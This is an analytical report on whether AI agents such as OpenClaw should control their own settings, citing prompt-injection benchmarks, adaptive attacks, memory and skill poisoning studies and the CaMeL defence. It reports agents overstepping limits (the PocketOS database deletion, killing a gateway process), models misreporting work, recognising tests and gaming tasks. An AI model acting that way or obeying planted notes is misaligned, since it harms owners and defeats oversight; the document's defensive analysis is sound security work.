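The case for denying the model authority over control state assumes only that hostile text sometimes determines what the model requests, and this may become very rare. If models resisted manipulation and followed their instructions reliably enough, checks outside the model would prevent little harm and would still get in the way of legitimate work. How reliable models need to be depends on how often the agent is attacked and whether the damage from one failure outlasts the session.

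### How small risks add up

Suppose every attack succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attack doesn't affect the next. An agent that meets n attacks resists them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks succeeds is about 63 per cent. Lowering that chance to 1 per cent would require a success rate of about one in 100,000.

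Here n is the number of attacks an agent encounters, and most pages it reads presumably contain none. An agent that visits only a few well-known sites might encounter three attacks in a year, a risk of 0.3 per cent if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. An agent that answers email from the public could encounter 1,000 much sooner. The owner can lower n by restricting what the agent reads, but will seldom know its value, because failed attacks may go unnoticed.

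The formula also counts every successful attack equally, although some do damage for much longer. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions and meets one attack in each, again with a success rate p of 0.1 per cent. If a successful attack spoils only its own session, the owner should expect one bad session. If it changes a setting and nobody notices, every later session is bad too. Session k is then bad if any of the first k attacks succeeded, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Summing this over all the sessions gives an average of about 368 bad ones. If the owner restored a clean copy of the settings after every tenth session, the average would fall to between five and six.

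The model is equally hard to fool in all of these cases, so an attack success rate that an owner accepts when the agent summarises web pages may be far too high when it can change settings.

### Where independence fails

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older Claude model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The attacker succeeded at least once in 33.6 per cent of cases with ten attempts and in 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with 100.

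The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Early attempts succeed in the easy situations, and further attempts in the hard ones achieve little. In the extreme case, a model that always fails in 5 per cent of situations and never in the rest has a 5 per cent failure rate whether it is attacked once or 100 times in each.

If an attacker learns from his failures, however, p rises from one attempt to the next and the formula gives too low a figure.

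Failures can also happen to many owners at once. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks in Gray Swan's public contests also worked on other models. Agents that run the same model presumably share even more weaknesses. A company with 1,000 such agents might see no failures for months, then many in a week once somebody finds an attack that works.

### What tests of recent models found

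Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the safety testing documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat took figures for several kinds of Claude agent from Anthropic's cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison across companies on a Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in late 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its first results. All the figures below are for indirect prompt injection.

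| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same agent, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same agent, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
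| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, no safeguards | Per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with safeguards | Per attempt | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
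| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The best models have improved quickly. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, which was released about two months later. But an agent product such as OpenClaw lets its owner pick the model, and the gap between the best and worst models on Gray Swan's tracker is very large. A rule that gives a model authority over settings would therefore have to specify which models qualify.

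How well a model resists attacks also depends on the kind of agent. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack as a coding agent in a restricted environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts. A personal assistant that browses the web and uses its owner's apps is probably closer to the second case, so the coding result is weak evidence that it would resist attacks.

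Much of the protection also comes from software around the model. The safeguards on Opus 4.8's browser agent cut the attack success rate from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent. The lower rate is only partly a reason to trust the model, because it depends on safeguards that an operator running the same model in another product may not have.

In October 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, where higher is better, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the second score means that 2.87 per cent of attacks succeed, and attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 24 attacks succeeds is slightly better than even. The score is hard to compare with the others. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, only against attacks it already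 knew, on the connectors that link the model to outside services.

### What a score of zero means

The best result in favor of trusting the model is in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that in Anthropic's own software, no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. This is a real improvement over earlier models. About seven months earlier, OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

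Still, a small test can't establish a very low rate. If attacks succeeded in 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, there would be no successes in 129 scenarios about 5 per cent of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a success rate anywhere from zero to roughly 2 per cent, assuming that real attackers try the same sorts of things as the testers.

Models may not be reliable enough to hold authority. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting in which an automatic safety check replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed an attack for that setting and succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample. Both results can be accurate,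 because the firm measured how the agent handled scenarios the firm had chosen, while Rehberger looked for one the agent would handle badly.

Researchers had seen this pattern before. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers reported success rates near zero for attackers. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker proposes an input, sees how well it did, and improves it. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time:

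- Two defences that work by wording the prompt more carefully had let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.
- A model that its developers had trained to resist injection went from 2 per cent to 96 per cent.
- PIGuard, a separate program that screens text for injections, held up somewhat better but still failed 71 per cent of the time.

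The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger attacking through a web page lacks. They had plenty of computing power, and in some experiments they could see a detector's confidence scores. A stranger usually can't watch someone else's agent fail, but can run the same model and practise on it before publishing the page. The defences and models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't carry over to Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol. There is still reason to discount a near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks, because the defences with such scores were often among the easiest to break.

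Developers have partly accepted this. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models, partly because those models had already reached top scores on the commonly used robustness tests.

Large contests are a tougher test than a fixed list of attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one held with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. In it, 464 attackers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model withstood them all. To win, a contestant had to hijack the agent and keep the user from noticing. The second condition matters especially for settings, because the average of 368 bad sessions assumed that nobody noticed the change. Studies of memory poisoning separately measure how often planted text becomes part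 of an agent's memory.

### Failures without an attacker

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the company's side as its founder:

1. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match (Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026)).
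2. It didn't stop to ask anyone. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It used an access token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed deletion.
4. The volume held the live data and the recent backups. One request removed both.

According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, the request took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation or restrict the token to the staging environment. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the lost data from its own off-site copies.

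The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some caution about the details because part of the account is the chatbot's own explanation of what it did. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The deletion itself isn't in doubt, but one case can't show how often agents do this.

As far as anyone has reported, no hostile text was involved, so perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have saved the database. The mistake was disastrous because of the access the token gave the agent. An agent with access only to the staging environment could have made the same decision and destroyed only test data. PocketOS may well have believed that its agent was limited in this way. That is a problem for the proposal to give each agent its own narrow identity, which works only if the agent can't obtain a more powerful credential during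 its task.

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, after finding a related weakness. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done. A model with both faults may do things nobody authorised and make it harder for the user to find out.

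The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company caught the problem and gave up a release because of it. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to give a model permanent authority, because the preceding version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on this point. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra's successor was not good enough to release. An owner who gave GPT-6 Astra control of his settings because of its record would have had to reconsider at every update, and many owners don't choose when their provider updates a model.

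Even the record of GPT-6 Astra was mixed. Socket, a security vendor, notes that independent testers saw it attempt simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and create fake identities. OpenAI later added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But the new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how reliable it is in use.

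A model would also need to behave well when no one is attacking it, which is a separate quality from resisting attackers. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica gives rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that cuts corners this way might loosen a setting that keeps it from finishing a task, even without an attacker.

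OpenAI's own precautions suggest that it doesn't rely entirely on its models to behave well. After test versions of its models reached outside systems, it paused training of the most capable ones, and according to Bloomberg it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That barrier works whatever the model tries to do. Models in training may behave worse than finished ones, so these precautions don't settle how an owner should treat a released model.

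### The comparison with human employees

Employees also fall for fraudulent emails and delete the wrong database, and companies still let them make payments and run servers. If an agent errs no more often than the person who would otherwise do the job, it seems unreasonable to disqualify it for a single failure. It is harder to say whether agents meet that standard, because a fair comparison would need people and agents to do the same work with the same access. Companies also rely on safeguards as well as an employee's reliability, and those safeguards may or may not work on a model.

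Liability is a poor way to make a model careful, because a model has no salary or savings to lose. An employee may lose her job for wiping a database or go to prison for stealing, so she has reason to be careful. When a model causes a loss, the operator bears it and may try to recover it from the suppliers. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway as well as the model. Liability can still make those companies issue narrower tokens or add confirmation steps, but those measures improve the controls outside the model.

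Shutting down a misled agent is also less useful than dismissing a gullible clerk, because the company may have hundreds more agents running the same model.

People work slowly, which protects companies even though nobody planned it. A person who sets out to delete a storage volume has to find the right page, may hesitate over the name, and may mention it to a colleague. The PocketOS agent's request took nine seconds. An operator can restore some of the delay, for instance by having the storage service keep deleted data for a week. Delay suits deletions and changes to settings, which can usually wait. It doesn't help with a leaked password, and it would make an agent useless if its job is to respond quickly.

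A fraudster who telephones employees is also limited by having to persuade them one at a time, and a suspicious employee may warn the rest. But an attacker with his own copy of a model can try thousands of variations of an attack on it without alerting anyone.

Separate approval carries over best, because software can enforce it without the model's cooperation. If Railway had required a person to confirm the deletion, someone at PocketOS could have stopped it. For this to work, the agent must not be able to give the approval itself or find a credential that makes approval unnecessary. The person must also see the actual change, not just the agent's description of it, because a model that leaves obstacles out of its reports may also leave them out of its requests. OpenClaw's delegation tool meets this second condition for restricted runs.

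Companies also withhold some kinds of authority from employees they trust completely. A bookkeeper may pay suppliers, but she normally can't raise her own payment limit or switch off the audit log, even after years without a mistake. Treating an agent like a good employee would therefore mean giving it a lot of work but no say over its own limits. A sole trader sets her own limits, but she also bears the losses if she sets them badly.

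## Whether protecting configuration helps while memory, skills and the shell stay writable

An operator has to guard more than one tool to keep an agent from changing its own limits. OpenClaw's April 2026 allowlist stopped the model from loosening its sandbox through the `gateway` tool. But an agent that runs shell commands from its owner's account can usually edit `openclaw.json` directly. An attacker who can get the model to call `gateway` by planting instructions on a web page can probably also get it to run a command that edits the file. If so, he can bypass the allowlist by doing little more than rewriting those instructions.

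### Other routes to the same result

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, a guard protects a setting only if every route to that setting passes through a check. An attacker may not need the setting at all. If he can't connect the agent to his MCP server, he can try to have it write a skill whose script contacts his server, or save a note telling it to send him copies of invoices. OpenClaw documents controls for most of these routes:

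| Route | Control | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a settings change | `gateway` can't write settings, and the delegation tool checks each request | Runs with Full Access make permitted changes without a person's approval |
| Edit the configuration file with a file tool | An optional setting confines file tools to the agent's workspace | The setting doesn't cover shell commands |
| Edit the same file from the shell | A sandbox or command approvals | Both are off by default |
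| Create a scheduled job | Operators can deny the agent the `cron` tool | If they allow it, a job keeps running after the conversation that created it ends |
| Write to a memory or identity file | A sandboxed agent can have a read-only workspace, or no access to it | In a writable workspace, the agent can save whatever a page told it to |
| Install or edit a skill | The operator's own program can check an install and block it | An edit to an existing skill takes effect on the next turn, presumably without that check |
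| Install a plugin | The same install check, a list of permitted plugins, and a warning about new sources | A plugin runs inside the gateway with the gateway's privileges |

Confining file tools to the workspace protects `openclaw.json`, which is outside it, but leaves the agent's memory, identity files and skills writable because they are inside it.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, describe a case in which the workspace limit worked and the agent still did damage. A user told OpenClaw to eliminate a suspected intruder at once, without asking for confirmation:

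1. The agent inspected the machine's network traffic and noticed that its own gateway had no authentication and accepted outside connections.
2. It tried to block the suspicious addresses, but the firewall program wasn't installed.
3. It tried to edit `openclaw.json` to turn on authentication. OpenClaw refused because the file was outside the workspace.
4. It tried to restart the gateway, couldn't find the service, and killed the process instead. The gateway did not recover.

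This case involved no hostile text, and the edit that OpenClaw refused would have made the system safer. The limit on file access protected the settings, but the agent took down the gateway by other means.

### An untrusted model and trusted memory

An early-2026 copy of OpenClaw's security policy calls the model untrusted but trusts the memory files that the model writes. It classes `MEMORY.md` and the files in the `memory` folder as "trusted local operator state", and says that anyone who can edit them has already crossed the boundary around the trusted operator. But the model edits these files in ordinary use to remember things from one session to the next. Read literally, the policy either makes the model a trusted operator or lets an untrusted writer produce trusted text.

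Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model gives every program and file an integrity level, and a program may write to a file only if its level is at least as high as the file's. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* cites Biba's model as a basis for protecting stored state. Under this rule, a language model that has just read a stranger's web page may not write to the memory file if its level is now lower than the file's. An operator can satisfy the rule by blocking the write or by treating the memory file as no more reliable than the page, but OpenClaw's policy requires neither.

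The rule about crossing the boundary makes more sense if it concerns people. OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify workspace memory trust boundary*, the change that introduced the rule, gives an example of a report the maintainers would reject, in which an attacker writes hostile content into a memory file and the agent's memory search later returns it. Someone who can already write to the owner's disk could do much worse, so the search feature gives them little extra power. OpenClaw's defence of the rule also concerns people, since it rests on the assumption that each gateway has one trusted operator.

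This defence doesn't cover an attack from a web page. The page's author has no access to the disk and isn't a second user of the gateway, and only needs the model to save a note. A report of such an attack might well be closed, because OpenClaw excludes prompt injection that crosses no security boundary and doesn't count recall from memory files as a boundary.

OpenClaw has used a better test for a related kind of report. Another revision of its policy, found in the software package *moe-reference 1.3.6*, covers claims that unpacking an archive is unsafe because someone had already planted links in a skill or tool folder. The maintainers reject such a claim unless the reporter shows "an untrusted path" by which an attacker could have planted the links. Applied to memory, the same test would admit a report in which an ordinary web page got its text into `MEMORY.md`.

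OpenClaw's later documentation tells operators to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them. Operators who follow this advice must count the model among those who can modify the folders, since an agent with a writable workspace can write a skill itself.

### What planted notes and skills did in tests

Deng and colleagues used a prompt injection to make OpenClaw add an invented rule to `MEMORY.md` that required it to refuse any request mentioning C++. In a later session, the agent refused a harmless request for a short C++ program. They also got an agent to create a fake weather skill with a description that made the agent prefer it to the real one. A later question about the weather triggered the fake skill. These are single demonstrations, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work.

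*Your Agent, Their Asset* reports how often a similar two-stage attack succeeded. The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to Gmail, local files and a test account at Stripe, the payment company. They planted something in the agent's stored state, then sent an ordinary-looking request that would do harm if the agent relied on it. For instance, they had the agent record that its owner regularly issued certain refunds, and later asked for "the usual refund pass". The agent issued the refunds, whereas without the note it asked for confirmation first.

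The study covered 12 kinds of harm and 88 test cases per model, and the researchers repeated everything five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation:

| Model | Nothing planted | Malicious skill | False identity or trusted contact | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
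| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |

These rates are weak evidence of how easily a web page could plant the same material, because the false facts and identities arrived as direct messages to the agent. An agent that saves what it is told to in its owner's chat is mostly doing its job. In half of the false-fact cases, the fact stayed in the conversation and was never saved to a file.

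The second stage is more informative because the researchers also tested it separately, with the false material already in the files. Opus 4.6 acted on a false fact in `MEMORY.md` 80 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent when the fact had come up earlier in the same conversation. The rates were 98.3 and 80 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, and almost equal for GPT-5.4. Some models are apparently more likely to act on a stored note than on a recent message, which makes memory a good place for an attacker to plant false information.

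Opus 4.6 followed hostile instructions in a skill's text only 3.3 per cent of the time, but it ran skills with hostile scripts every time because it hadn't read the scripts and so couldn't object to them. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script first and refused, but 77.1 per cent of the script attacks still succeeded. Using a model that is better at spotting hostile text won't help much if the agent runs scripts without reading them.

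None of the 12 harms required a change to the agent's settings. The agents emailed passport scans, cancelled subscriptions and deleted mail with permissions they already had. Perfectly protecting the configuration would have prevented these harms only if the protected settings had already been strict.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security* also tests attacks that begin with outside content. Its benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 60 tasks on persisted state:

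- In 20, the user asks the agent to process an email or document containing hostile text, which the agent may save to memory.
- In 10, a skill or earlier tampering has changed the memory file directly, without going through the model.
- In 20, there is no hostile text. The user's own request leads the agent to save passwords in its notes, where a later question can bring them out.
- In 10, a skill changes the gateway's configuration.

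The researchers ran these tasks on OpenClaw and two related products. NemoClaw runs the gateway and the agent's tools under separate user accounts. SeClaw has more defences, including a memory audit with snapshots and rollback, and it also has fewer settings to change. These are the shares of the 60 tasks in which the attack succeeded:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
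| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

The OpenClaw version tested dates from March 2026, before the wider configuration guard, so the results don't cover that guard. None of the three products locked its configuration file against the agent. But six of the ten configuration attacks were impossible on SeClaw because it lacked the settings they targeted.

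Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 55.7 per cent of the time on OpenClaw and 45.3 per cent on SeClaw, a difference of about six tasks out of 60. On the tasks that the memory audit and rollback were meant to cover, the average success rate fell by only about one percentage point. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the missing settings, which is some evidence that protecting configuration helps even while memory stays writable.

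Results varied widely between models, however. With GPT-5.4, successful attacks fell from 46 on OpenClaw to 18 on SeClaw, and the ten configuration tasks can account for at most ten of that drop of 28. With Opus 4.6, successful attacks rose from 6 to 19. SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the memory audit's effect. It does show that an operator can't assume a hardened product will be safer with every model.

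### What each remedy costs an agent that learns

An operator can make some files read-only with little loss of function. If the operator locks `AGENTS.md` and leaves `MEMORY.md` writable, the agent can still learn that a customer prefers email but can't rewrite the rule that refunds need approval. The owner then has to make any improvements to the agent's operating rules. If the operator locks memory too, the agent can't carry what it learns from one session to the next.

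The lock has to be outside the model's control, such as a file permission that stops the account running the agent's tools from writing to the file. Separate accounts protect a file only if the agent's account can't write to it. NemoClaw's separate accounts reduced successful attacks by only about two percentage points on the 60 tasks. ZeroClaw, a similar agent, goes further in some kinds of session by limiting its file and shell tools to the project directory. Its memory, identity files and schedules are in another directory.

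Provenance labels would leave memory writable but record where each note came from. Palo Alto Networks criticises OpenClaw for storing web text, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without trust levels or expiry dates. With labels, the host could refuse to send a password to an address that appears only in a note taken from a web page. In the terms Chen and colleagues use for stored files, a label adds to what a defence can observe, so the defence could distinguish a hostile write from a legitimate one with the same text.

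But a model often writes one note from several sources. If it has read an email, two web pages and a message from its owner, the software can't easily tell which of them a sentence came from. The safe rule is to give the whole note the label of its least reliable source. An agent that browses all day would then have many notes, including accurate ones, that it couldn't use for anything important. Labels also wouldn't have exposed the false facts in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, because those arrived through the chat, as the owner's messages do.

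A third remedy is to hold each write until the owner has reviewed it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tests a rough version of this, a paragraph in `AGENTS.md` that tells the agent to show any proposed change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. Averaged over the four models, the share of hostile writes that went through fell from 87 to 5 per cent. But the share of legitimate updates that went through also fell, from 100 per cent to between 0.5 and 13.2 per cent, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that agents can't tell hostile writes from legitimate ones, and that protecting the files effectively stops the agent from learning.

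The first conclusion is well supported. Sonnet 4.5 let through a larger share of the hostile writes (16.8 per cent) than of the legitimate ones (13.2 per cent). The second conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers counted an update as successful only if the file had changed, and nobody appears to have approved the proposals, so updates awaiting approval counted as blocked. With an owner present, the agent could still learn, but the owner would have to decide on each update.

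The owner can also judge some of these notes better than any program can. If an attacker plants a false backup address, a program may have no outside record to check it against, but the owner knows whether the address is his. He is much less likely to spot a harmful line in a script. Before an install, OpenClaw lets the operator's own program inspect the files, and if that program returns a warning, a person must confirm the install.

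The instruction in `AGENTS.md` was also only text, which the model could ignore. Software could enforce the same rule by letting the agent use a new note for the rest of the session and loading it into later sessions only after the owner accepts it. The owner of an agent that saves ten notes a day would then have to make ten decisions, or do one longer review in the evening. Until the owner accepted them, even notes worth saving would be missing from later sessions.

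Rollback interferes least with learning because the agent can write freely and the operator restores an earlier copy if something goes wrong, but someone has to notice the problem. Deng and colleagues suggest checking each update for new rules or unauthorised preferences, watching for odd behaviour afterwards, and restoring a trusted copy if the agent drifts. SeClaw's small average improvement on memory attacks suggests caution about automatic checks, although its design may differ from theirs. Restoring a whole file also deletes every correct note written since the snapshot. Removing only the bad note avoids this but may miss later notes the agent based on it, and neither method recovers money the agent has already refunded.

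Adding warnings to the agent's files doesn't limit its ability to learn, but it gives less protection. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tests this on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack rates. False facts still caused harm 35.8 per cent of the time with safety facts in `MEMORY.md`, and 55 per cent of the time with safety principles in `AGENTS.md`. A skill containing a checklist for the agent to follow before any consequential action cut the rate to 17.5 per cent for false facts and 9.2 per cent for false identities. But malicious skills still succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time, because their scripts ran without going through the checklist. The checklist also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent didn't use it on its own, and false facts worked 71.7 per cent of the time.

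An operator can use different remedies for rule files, skills and memory. Locking the rule files takes little effort, and so does reviewing skills before installation, since an agent probably adds few of them. Memory changes constantly, so labels and rollback suit it better, with the owner reviewing only notes that contain payment details, addresses or standing instructions.

### What a partial guard still achieves

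A defender of OpenClaw's configuration guard can reply that it blocks some attacks, even if others get around it, and that it records changes. Whether this is true depends mainly on the shell and the scripts, and less on memory.

A poisoned note can only change what the model tries to do. If the note leads the model to request that the sandbox be turned off, the host can still refuse. But a script or shell command running under the owner's account can edit the configuration file without sending a request the guard would see. An operator can therefore leave memory writable without defeating the guard, as long as shell commands, scripts and plugins can't edit the settings. The guard then limits the damage from a false note to what the existing permissions allow, which can still include harm such as unwanted refunds.

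If the shell is unconfined, the guard stops only the attacks and mistakes that use the guarded tool. This can still help against a careless attacker or a model that gives up after a refusal. But in Deng and colleagues' case, the agent tried something else after OpenClaw refused its edit, even though nobody was attacking it.

Closing one attack route can also make another more effective. On OpenClaw, the models in the SafeClawArena tests wrote notifications as free text and could leave out a password. SeClaw replaced this with a notification tool with a required message-body field, and some models put the password there. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, this helps explain why attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro through persisted state and prompt injection succeeded more often on SeClaw, although the overall attack success rate for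 that model barely changed.

OpenClaw's delegation tool logs each change it makes to the configuration, but this log doesn't include direct edits from the shell. An incomplete log can still reveal tampering if the software regularly compares the configuration file with the last recorded change, since a mismatch means something bypassed the tool. This only works if the agent can't access the log or the program that does the comparison. In the version of OpenClaw that SafeClawArena tested, the gateway's general log was an ordinary file without integrity protection. It also recorded the details of every tool call, including passwords, and an agent asked to read its recent logs could repeat them in its reply.

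Plugins can defeat even a well-protected record, because they run inside the gateway that writes it. In SafeClawArena, malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins bundled with skills, so its users can't extend the agent that way.

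## What controls outside the model cost and what they miss

SeClaw's users give up plugins in exchange for protection. Most controls outside the model involve a similar trade-off, because a check strict enough to stop an attack will sometimes stop work the owner wanted. To judge such a control, an operator needs to know how many attacks still succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still finishes. Researchers have measured both several times for CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025.

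### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on a proposal that Simon Willison made in 2023. He suggested giving an assistant two models, one that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that DeepMind found in his idea. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but he can corrupt the data that a legitimate step uses. CaMeL therefore checks the data as well. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

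1. The planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planning model can't read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks it for Bob's address.
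4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. The address counts as untrusted because the email does. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data and don't grant a right, as Hardy's tokens do.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for `send_email`, a small function that someone wrote in advance. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and Bob's address isn't a known one, the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

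If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the attack fails because the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model, which reads the email, can't add one. For the same reason, a poisoned page could not change an agent's settings if the owner had asked only for a summary. But if the email gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the quarantined model may accept it, and only the policy in step 5 can stop the reminder.

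### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo "while maintaining comparable task performance". Later tests agree about the attacks but not about the tasks. Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on, using 629 attacked tasks and 97 ordinary ones:

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL |
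|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Designers of rival systems ran both tests and had little reason to tune CaMeL for them. Hempel and colleagues also had nobody to approve blocked actions. With a user present, the agent could have asked for approval and might have completed some of the tasks it failed.

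Much of the loss comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, the number fell from 34 to 18. The policies stopped very few additional attacks. With MiMo-v2.5, attacks succeeded in four of 382 runs without policies and none of 357 with them. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan would never have called, so separating the two models was usually enough. However, these attacks were fixed, and an attacker who knew that the policies were off could concentrate on corrupting data.

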